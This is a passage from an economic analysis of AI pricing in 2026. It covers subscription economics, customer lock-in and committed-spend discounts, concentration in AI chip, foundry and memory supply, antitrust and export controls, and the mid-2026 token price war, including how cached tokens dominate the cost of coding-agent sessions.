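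If sales stopped growing, the company could return to profit by spending less on the next model, without charging customers more. But it would then risk falling behind its rivals, so it might prefer to raise prices if customers would accept the increase. Its rivals would face the same choice, and one that had already recovered its training costs could keep its prices low.

Anthropic would have covered its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 if it had sold the same number of tokens at prices 3.3% higher. OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6 times as high to cover its costs in 2025. Forecasts that businesses will pay twice as much therefore fit OpenAI's 2025 accounts much better than Anthropic's 2026 accounts.

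A host can also profit from its early customers without raising its price. If the cost of serving tokens falls by 80% and competition forces the price down by only 40%, the host's margin grows while customers pay less. Anthropic may already be in this position. Its margin on serving customers grew greatly in a year, even though price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter.

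### Flat-fee subscriptions

The best argument that today's prices are subsidized concerns subscriptions, where customers pay a fixed monthly fee instead of a price per token. In June 2026, Morales reported that a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cover up to $14,000 of use at metered prices, 70 times the fee.

OpenAI's cost is lower than the metered price, which includes a markup. Anthropic's overall figures suggest that its serving costs are 15% of its metered prices. If the same were true of OpenAI, $14,000 of use would cost $2,100 to serve, and OpenAI would still lose $1,900 a month on a subscriber who used that much. But most subscribers probably use far less than their plans allow, and their fees help cover the cost of serving the heaviest users.

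If 100 subscribers each pay $200, the host collects $20,000. If seven of them use the full $14,000 and the rest use $300 each, serving all of them costs about $18,900, which leaves the host about $1,100. With eight such users, the host loses about $900. A subscription can therefore be profitable for years and then become unprofitable when a few customers change their habits. AI agents make it much easier to use a plan's full allowance because they can work through many steps without waiting for a person.

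Anthropic's subscriptions as a whole probably covered the cost of serving them. They brought in about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic reported for serving all its customers. This evidence would be weaker if Anthropic recorded some of the cost of serving subscribers elsewhere, for example as marketing. Subscriptions made up 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, so even a large subsidy to subscribers would not mean that businesses paying metered prices were also subsidized.

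### Price rises that leave the list price unchanged

Some list prices rose in spring 2026, but hosts also raised what certain customers paid without changing the price per token. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, an outside tool for running AI agents, so they had to pay per token to keep using Claude with it. A subscriber whose $200 plan had covered $1,000 of use at per-token prices would pay five times as much if all of that use were billed per token.

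*AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* describes how large companies also lost flat fees when Anthropic began charging them based on how much AI they use. By November, its standard enterprise plan cost $20 a month per user, plus metered rates for all use, according to Sacra. Anthropic also charges $0.08 an hour to run agents on its own systems, in addition to charging for the tokens they use. An agent that ran all day for a 30-day month would add $57.60 to the bill, before tokens.

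The number of tokens in a given text can also change if a provider replaces its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer for its models in 2026. If a new tokenizer splits the same document into 20% more tokens, processing the document costs 20% more at the same list price. Comparisons of prices per million tokens do not show this increase.

Scarce computing capacity explains many of these changes at least as well as the end of an introductory offer does. When OpenClaw lost access, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was giving priority to customers of its own products and its metered service. *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (Albergotti, 2026) likewise connects the subscription tiers OpenAI introduced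 in September to a shortage of computing capacity.

A chip shortage makes a generous subscription much more expensive to provide. Usage that would sell for $1,000 at metered rates might cost a host $150 to serve when it has idle chips. When all its chips are busy, giving that usage to a subscriber means turning away a customer who would have paid the $1,000. Even a host with no plan to exploit anyone would then tighten its subscription limits, so the shortage would reach users as smaller allowances instead of higher list prices.

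The choice of which customers to restrict supports the scarcity explanation. A host exploiting lock-in would raise prices most for the customers who found it hardest to leave. The OpenClaw restriction applied to people who used an unusually large amount of computing through another developer's software, and many of them could probably switch models easily. If scarcity was the main cause, limits should loosen as the capacity hosts have ordered arrives in 2027. If hosts tighten limits further while chips sit idle, the introductory-price view will look much stronger.

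Customers can also respond by using less AI. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* mentions executives who were considering hiring engineers in India because Claude Code had become so expensive. Even a customer who cannot switch to another model may refuse to pay twice as much for the current one.

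### How hard it is to change models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) provides early evidence on switching. Andrey Fradkin, who later worked with Demirer on the larger study of OpenRouter, collected daily figures for 249 models between January and April 2025. He studied how demand changed when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Customers adopted all three within weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly even though no earlier Gemini model had led the main benchmarks, which suggests that customers were willing to try a developer without an established lead. Popular coding tools also used several models at once. Roo Code, for example, mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent a lot of work to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its users could change models without replacing the tool.

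Yet some customers stayed loyal even though switching was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost $3 per million input tokens to Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60.4% on a coding test to Gemini's 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test did not measure, or that customers may have preferred the brand or the way it worked with their tools. Only the way it worked with their tools resembles the switching cost in Klemperer's model. A customer who stays because the model is better will leave when a rival catches up.

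Fradkin's results have limits. Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's growth came from a free version, and he had no price changes from which to measure how customers respond to price. His figures also leave out ChatGPT and popular coding tools such as Cursor. The period he studied ended before most companies had given agents much access to their systems.

An expensive model can also be a sensible choice if it fails less often. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) estimates that one attempt at a typical task cost $0.60 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $0.13 with Muse Spark 1.1. If a failed attempt costs $10 in employee time, Opus is worth the extra 47 cents once it lowers the chance of failure by about five percentage points. A company that keeps paying for Opus for this reason is not locked in.

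Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release does a task better. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, so even a few such moves could be expensive for it.

### How agents and company data could increase lock-in

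An agent that reads a company's documents, edits its code and remembers earlier work is harder to replace than the model behind a chat window, which may take an afternoon to swap. Anthropic lets customers connect Claude to their own applications, store instructions for recurring tasks and run agents on Anthropic's systems. A customer that leaves may have to rebuild some of this and check the new agent for mistakes the old one didn't make.

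Customers who switch models can keep some of their work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, so a connection built for Claude can also serve another model that supports the protocol. Written instructions are easy to copy, though they may need changes. An agent's accumulated memory and the tests a company has designed around the agent's behaviour are harder to transfer.

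Security approval can also keep customers with a supplier. A bank might spend months checking how a new company stores its data before any employee can use its models. Buying through a cloud marketplace can shorten these checks, because the bank may already have approved the cloud company. A bank that buys Claude through Google's cloud service, for example, can try Gemini on the same service. The bank is freer to change models but depends more on its cloud company, which would find it easier to raise prices.

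As customers use more tokens, a fixed switching cost becomes smaller per token. By September 2026, Anthropic's customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it. If they also used nine times as many tokens, the switching cost in the earlier closed-model example would fall from $1 per million tokens to 11 cents. This is why the price rises less in the last row of the two-period example's table. However, customers who use AI for more tasks also have more agents to rebuild if they switch, so their total switching costs may grow too.

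Growth also gives Anthropic a reason to delay any price rise. A customer can leave its existing agents on Claude and choose another model for its next project, so Anthropic has to compete for that project as it would for a new customer's. It could lose new work worth much more if it charges too much for existing work.

### Discounts for committed spending

The discounts that Anthropic offers for multi-year commitments create a more direct kind of lock-in. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million a year with one host, and a rival offers to do half of that work for $3 million, which is 40% less than the first host charges. Switching would save the company $2 million if it had made no commitment, but because it would still owe the first host the full $10 million, its total bill would rise to $13 million. The rival could not win that work at any price above zero until the contract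 ended or the company's needs grew beyond what it had committed to buy.

Few of Anthropic's sales are committed in this way so far. Its contracted future revenue grew by $3 billion in the third quarter, to $13.8 billion, but that total is still less than 11 weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

A commitment that fixes the token rate can also protect the customer, because the host can't raise the price until the contract ends, even if chip rents double. But the customer will probably want newer models before then, and a contract signed in 2026 cannot easily set the price of a model that doesn't exist yet. The host could honour the old rate and charge more for the new model.

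These contracts let a host offer a generous discount to win a company, then a smaller one at renewal, once the company has built its agents around the host's models. The list price can stay the same, and a new customer might still pay less than it would have a year earlier. If hosts have been charging introductory prices, businesses will most likely find out when they renew the contracts they are signing now.

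## Is the supply of AI chips becoming more or less concentrated?

Hosts' costs depend partly on how much power chip suppliers have. In 2026, the trend in supplier concentration differed by stage of production. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record, while SK Hynix lost ground to Samsung in HBM. Nvidia stayed far ahead in chip design, although some of its largest customers also design chips.

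The market shares below come from Epoch AI, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026), 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026), and SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, which quotes the research firm IDC. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers.

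| Stage | Largest companies | What the share covers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 81% | AI data-centre chips, 2026 | Unclear |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC 72.5% | Revenue from chips of all kinds, second quarter of 2026 | Record high |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix down from 64% a year earlier |
| All DRAM, including HBM | Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Combined share almost unchanged in a quarter |
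| Ownership of AI chips | Five hyperscalers 71% | Computing capacity, end of 2025 | Up from 63% in early 2024 |

### Nvidia's share of chip design

SentiSense finds that most estimates of Nvidia's share fall between 70% and 86%, depending on whether share is measured by revenue or chips and on what counts as an AI chip. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies that make AI processors and estimates that one of them has 95% of the market. He expects only 25 to remain by 2030. The other 107 share 5% of sales, so losing most of them would barely affect today's prices, though it would matter more if one of them could have become a serious rival.

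Nvidia's share of chip revenue overstates its share of the computing capacity that hosts can use. Google and Amazon install most of their chips in their own data centres, so revenue statistics include those chips at roughly what they cost to make, or leave them out. Suppose Nvidia sells 60 units of capacity at $4 each and Google makes 40 units for itself at $1.50 each. Nvidia then has 60% of the capacity and 80% of the spending. The actual gap between Nvidia's two shares is about as wide. Epoch AI put its share of total capacity at just over 60% at the start of 2026. Epoch AI also found that Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPU chips.

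Nvidia's sales do not yet suggest that it is losing its lead. Its data-centre revenue grew by 110% in a year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, so rivals' combined sales would have had to more than double to take any share from it. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, shows that sales to smaller clouds, industry and other businesses rose by 195%, to $47.5 billion. Sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion, which implies growth of about 71% and a fall in their share of the total from 69% to 56%. Their share may have fallen because companies with their own chips need Nvidia less than companies without them, though neoclouds' heavy borrowing could also explain it.

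### What Nvidia's margin shows

Nvidia's gross margin is better evidence of its power over prices than its market share, because a company with a large share may have little such power if customers could easily leave. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Its sales doubled over the same period, so it grew without cutting prices relative to its costs.

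It expects 71% to 72% in the following quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027. Nvidia's customers expect servers to become over 15% more expensive then.

Nvidia's margin affects how much a rise in memory prices could cost buyers. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make, and its memory then becomes $3 more expensive.

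| Nvidia's response | New price | New gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price the same | $100 | 72.0% |
| Add the $3 to the price | $103 | 72.8% |
| Raise the price enough to keep a 75% margin | $112 | 75.0% |

Nvidia's forecast is closest to the first row, so Nvidia may be absorbing much of the increase in memory costs for now. The early costs of producing a new chip, Vera Rubin, could also explain part of the fall in its margin. If Nvidia tries to get its old margin back in 2027, buyers will pay about $4 for every extra dollar that memory costs.

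### Manufacturing and packaging

TSMC's 72.5% share includes chips for phones, cars and many other products. It understates TSMC's position in AI chips, where the company makes nearly all the leading designs from outside China. Its closest competitors are Samsung, with 5.9%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, with 5.4% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*).

TSMC's revenue grew by 12.1% in the second quarter as it shipped more wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) and charged more for them on average. Samsung also raised its prices for advanced chips. A weak second supplier trying to win customers quickly would normally cut prices, so the increase suggests that even Samsung had more demand for these chips than it needed.

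AI chips also depend on advanced packaging, the step that places the processor and its HBM side by side on a shared base. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. According to SentiSense, TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity from about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 75,000 a year later. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging and TSMC's two most advanced production processes were still in short supply in September 2026. Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity, although Amazon had recently obtained more for its own chips.

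In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026), supply-chain sources describe TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power. TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to be 44% higher than in 2025. It can therefore decide which chip designers grow, and a designer it turns away has almost no other manufacturer to use.

### Memory is less concentrated but more expensive

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores well above 1,800, but its score is falling.

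| HBM shares | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026, revenue | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 |
| Second quarter of 2026, revenue | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 |
| UBS forecast for 2027, memory shipped | 41% | 39% | 20% (remainder) | 3,602 |
| Three equal companies | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3,333 |

*삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports both the UBS forecast and an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue to $7.6 billion. Bernstein worked from South Korean export statistics, and its growth rates imply that the two companies were already almost level in the second quarter. Counterpoint, which produced the second-quarter shares in the table, put SK Hynix about 50% ahead in that quarter. Some of Samsung's apparent gain may therefore come from comparing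 estimates made with different methods.

Memory is still expensive even though its makers' market shares have become more equal. SK Hynix's operating margin, the share of revenue left after all running costs, was 80% in the third quarter, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). Nvidia's was 67%. The three big memory makers had about 87% of DRAM revenue in both the second and third quarters, yet their combined revenue rose by about 24%, largely because of higher prices. Scarcity explains this increase much better than a change in concentration does.

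Bernstein estimates that HBM made up only about an eighth of Samsung's and SK Hynix's DRAM revenue. The rest came from other DRAM, much of it for ordinary servers. Memory makers use the same factories for both, and SK Hynix moved some capacity to other DRAM when it had trouble with its newest HBM in 2026. A chip designer that wants more HBM therefore has to offer memory makers at least as much profit as they would earn from selling server memory to a cloud company.

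TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise another 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026. 박 reports that price caps in long-term agreements cover about half of all purchases and will slow the increase. SK Hynix has such agreements with 14 major customers. Buyers without an agreement will pay more of the increase, and they are more likely to be small server makers than Nvidia.

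### Consolidation without a merger

Nvidia has strengthened its position mainly through licences, investments and advance orders. In December 2025 it announced a $17 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips, and hired several of Groq's executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Groq remained a separate company, so the number of firms designing chips did not fall, but a firm that loses its founder and other leading staff is a much weaker rival.

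Groq's design was also unusual in avoiding both of the industry's main bottlenecks. It used memory built into the processor instead of HBM, and GlobalFoundries made its first chip instead of TSMC. The built-in memory held only 230 megabytes per chip, so a model with 70 billion parameters in 8-bit form needed at least 305 chips. Groq might never have competed with Nvidia for most work, but its chips could have added to supply when other designers were waiting for HBM and packaging.

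#### Advance orders

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. In August, memory alone accounted for $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing what it sold in the October quarter, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at that rate.

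Such orders can increase supply, because a memory maker is more willing to build a factory when a customer has promised to buy its output. But until the factory opens, AMD and Google cannot have the wafers that Nvidia has reserved. The orders are also a risk for Nvidia, which will still have to pay for the parts if demand for AI falls. Like a host with idle chips, it may then do better by cutting prices than by leaving them unsold.

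#### Financing customers

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers if Shilov's two figures use the same definitions. Nvidia has bought shares in CoreWeave and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity makes lending to CoreWeave less risky, which lowers the interest CoreWeave pays. Suppose a neocloud borrows the full price of its chips and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts over five years, at 9% interest with Nvidia's guarantee or 12% without one. If it bought a rival's chips without a guarantee, they would have to cost about 7% less than Nvidia's for the repayments to be the same. The guarantee therefore works like a discount for that buyer, but Nvidia doesn't have to cut its price for anyone else. A smaller chip company can't match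 the offer unless lenders trust its guarantee as much as Nvidia's.

#### Deciding who gets scarce chips

A supplier with more orders than chips has to choose whom to serve first, and customers may worry that they will lose their place in line if they buy from a rival. Suppose a host needs 10,000 chips, which Nvidia sells for $40,000 each. The host could save $24 million by buying 2,000 of them from a rival for 30% less. If Nvidia then delivered the other 8,000 three months late, and each would have earned $3 an hour, the host would lose about $52 million, so a 50% chance of such a delay would be enough to cancel the saving.

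Fear of losing supply can discourage customers from dealing with Nvidia's rivals even if Nvidia never threatens them. In 2024, Jonathan Ross, who was then running the rival chipmaker Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that potential customers feared slower deliveries from Nvidia if it learned they were talking to his company. As a competitor, Ross had a reason to complain, and Nvidia has said that it allocates chips fairly. The fear would disappear if chips became plentiful.

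### Which other chips hosts can use

Hosts have more designs to choose from than Nvidia's share suggests.

| Chips | How a host can get them | Main manufacturer | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Buy them or rent from most clouds | TSMC | Yes |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | Buy them or rent from some clouds | TSMC | Yes |
| Google TPUs | Mostly rent from Google | TSMC | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium | Rent from Amazon | TSMC | Yes |
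| Cerebras | Buy systems or rent from Cerebras | TSMC | No |
| Huawei Ascend | Buy or rent, mostly in China | SMIC | Yes |

Altium's *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%* reports that AMD won a $60 billion agreement with Meta in early 2026. AMD's MI400 chips come with 432 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, is also developing a chip with OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a whole wafer.

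Anthropic, a large buyer, runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it can move work to whichever becomes cheaper or easier to get. Google and Amazon account for 84% of the minimum payments in its three take-or-pay contracts. Both also rent out Nvidia chips, but neither has to accept Nvidia's price when negotiating with Anthropic. But Anthropic depends on both companies, which own some of its shares and sell competing models.

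Few hosts are in this position. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that the world's AI computing capacity equaled about 20 million H100s, and that the leading developers used less than half of it.

### The cost of changing chips

Nvidia has spent almost two decades building CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its GPUs. AMD, Google and Amazon have equivalents. A host that serves popular open-weight models can often use free software that supports several kinds of chip. Making the models run fast is harder, because engineers may have to rewrite the parts of the program that move data in and out of memory, then check that the model's answers have not changed.

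The most that a host should pay for an Nvidia chip depends on the alternative:

Highest hourly price = hourly price of the other chip × Nvidia's speed advantage + switching cost per chip-hour

Suppose another chip costs $2 an hour, and an Nvidia chip serves two and a half times as many tokens in that hour. Without switching costs, a host would pay up to $5 an hour for the Nvidia chip. Now suppose moving the software costs $5 million, which the host can spread over two years of use.

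| Nvidia chips the host would replace | Switching cost per chip-hour | Highest price it would pay Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.85 | $7.85 |
| 1,000 | $0.29 | $5.29 |
| 10,000 | $0.03 | $5.03 |

As with closed models, large buyers are harder to overcharge than small ones. Altium argues that Meta's agreement with AMD proves that top AI developers can leave CUDA. Even if it does, the agreement is weak evidence that a host with 100 chips could do the same, because Meta has thousands of engineers and can spread the cost of switching over a $60 billion order. A small host would benefit more if AMD or free-software programmers did the necessary software work for everyone. AI coding tools may also make switching cheaper.

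Small hosts also have limited access to alternatives to Nvidia's chips. They have to rent Trainium from Amazon, which sells access to models itself, and if they build their service around TPUs, they will usually depend on Google. Hosts that want to avoid renting from hyperscalers will mostly find neoclouds with Nvidia chips. Hyperscalers' chips can still help them indirectly, because Anthropic's use of TPUs leaves more Nvidia chips for others.

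### Many designs, few factories

Five of the six chip families in the table come mainly from TSMC, and five of the six need HBM. If Google and Amazon win orders that would have gone to Nvidia, the same factories would still make the chips and the same three companies would still supply most of the memory.

Limited packaging capacity restricts how far competition between chip designers can lower prices. Suppose there is enough capacity to package 100 chips a month, and hosts are willing to pay $100 each for that many. Parts and manufacturing cost $25 per chip. If Nvidia is the only designer, it charges $100 per chip and keeps $75. If five designers compete, they still have only 100 chips to sell between them, so hosts still pay $100. The designers bid against each other for packaging and memory until most of the $75 goes to TSMC and the memory makers.

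The price hosts pay falls only when output rises. More chip designers can help raise output over time. They give foundries and memory makers a wider range of customers, and a design that produces more tokens from the same wafer increases output just as a bigger factory would. Once factories have spare capacity, competing designers also prevent Nvidia from keeping prices high by holding back chips. But while packaging and memory remain scarce, Nvidia could lose much of its market share without hosts paying less.

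SK Hynix's 80% margin and Nvidia's lower forecast suggest that some profit is already moving to memory makers. Both figures cover short periods, and memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms. If they collapse again, concentration in chip design will matter more because Nvidia would decide how much of the savings to pass on.

### Competition cases

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's general business practices for years, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). The department is also examining whether Nvidia structured its agreement with Groq as a licence to avoid antitrust scrutiny. *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

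Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, where many developers download open-weight models, could still change. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). The Justice Department is reportedly asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). If Hugging Face first released each new model in a version tuned for Nvidia's chips, hosts with other chips would have to do more work to run it. Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026), and the department could ask Nvidia to make that promise binding.

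European authorities have done less. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs between tasks. France's competition authority searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing.

In September 2025, China's market regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. China had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export rules later stopped Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips, so the case is linked to the trade dispute between the US and China and may end when that dispute does.

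The possible remedies would affect prices differently. A one-off fine would not change Nvidia's most profitable price. A ban on penalising customers who buy from rivals would help AMD and others win orders, and would lower prices if those rivals could get enough chips made. An order to sell GPUs and networking equipment separately would have a smaller effect. Networking makes up 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, based on figures from Epoch AI, so if competition cut its price by a fifth, a customer's total bill would fall by 3% to 4%. None of these remedies would increase the supply of HBM or packaging.

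### What export controls do

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has loosened the rules for some chips, including the H200 from December 2025, but Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer.

Within China, the controls remove Nvidia, the strongest seller, and leave its customers to Huawei and other local designers. But they also keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines and restrict imports of HBM, so local designers compete for a small supply of less efficient chips. China had about 15% of the world's leading AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026).

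Outside China, the controls push prices in both directions. Chips that Chinese companies would have bought go to other customers, which eases the shortage. But hosts also lose Huawei as a possible supplier. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, and few hosts will take that risk to save on hardware. Huawei is the only large designer in the table that does not rely on TSMC, so its chips would add more to supply than another American design would. In the longer run, sales to guaranteed customers at home could also fund Huawei and SMIC's growth into stronger exporters.

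Tokens are easier to export than chips. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for its popular V4.1 Flash model. A customer abroad who buys from DeepSeek may therefore be using Chinese hardware without importing any. American hosts that sell the same model on Nvidia chips have to compete with DeepSeek's price, at least for customers willing to send their data to China.

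## What happened to token prices when chip rents rose in 2026

The rise in chip rents in 2026 was a good test of whether expensive chips make tokens expensive. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and spot rents for the newer B200 more than doubled in six weeks that spring. Some token prices also rose in the first half of the year. But from July, OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly, and by November customers were paying far less per token than in the spring.

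### The price rises of spring

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April at twice the price of its previous model, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. In May, Tunguz's *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026) said that Google was raising the price of all its models, including the cheaper Flash line. Anthropic had not changed its prices for some time, and its Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

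Tunguz thought sellers cut prices "when cash is plentiful & share matters" and raise them when cash is tight, and he counted all three companies among those short of cash. That summer, he wrote in *There's not enough AI* that prices were "already increasing". He noted that Google's flagship output price had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations and that Anthropic's largest model, Fable 5, cost $50, twice the price of Opus 5.

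The higher prices were for new models. Closed models usually keep their launch price, so a customer could often avoid the increase by staying with an older one. A larger model also takes more chip time per token, so Fable 5 would have cost more than Opus 5 regardless of chip rents. Larger and better models therefore explain the increases as well as a chip shortage does.

### The price war

Prices then fell quickly. The prices in the table, in dollars per million tokens, are from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

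| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | Same price as GPT-5.5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | New small model |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Launch offer, made permanent on 10 August |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | New model |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | Down 80% |
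| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | Discount for three months |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | Cached input 75% cheaper than Fable 5's |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | Cached input 60% cheaper than Opus 5's, the rest 20% |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | Half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | About half the price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
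| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | Cached input half the price of GPT-6 Sol's |

The July cut came three weeks after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, whereas most cuts come months after a launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI also cut the price of Terra, its mid-sized model, by 20%. Amazon, which sells these models through its cloud, made the same cuts that day, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows.

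OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says the company was passing on savings from running its models more efficiently. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for calculations the company's chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that better low-level code for the GPUs cut serving costs by 20%. It also reports that improvements to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check at once, made token generation over 15% more efficient.

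If the two gains multiply, they reduce the cost of a token by about 30%. That more than covers Terra's 20% price cut but falls far short of Luna's 80%. OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not quantify, but competition more likely explains most of Luna's cut. Axios mentions pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Woolf reproduces OpenAI's own chart of model quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have compared poorly with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

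On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies again said they were passing on savings. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5. Lower costs made these price cuts affordable, but either company could have kept the savings as profit if it had not feared losing customers to the other. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, described a price war involving both cheaper new models and direct cuts to the price of expensive ones.

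Customers usually had to change models to get lower prices. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the list prices of 421 paid models every day from 22 August to 19 November. Only 6% of the closed models changed price, compared with almost half of the open-weight ones.

### Why cached tokens dominate coding bills

The cuts to cached-input prices matter a great deal to people who use coding agents. An agent works in steps, such as reading a file, changing a line and running a test. At each step it sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the host charges the cached rate for the part it has already processed.

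Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, then takes 100 steps that each add 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output. Over the session it sends 170,000 tokens of new input and the model generates 50,000 tokens of output. But the model rereads the growing conversation 99 times, which adds up to 11.88 million cached tokens, or 98% of all tokens in the session. With Opus 5, those cached tokens cost $5.94 of the $8.04 bill.

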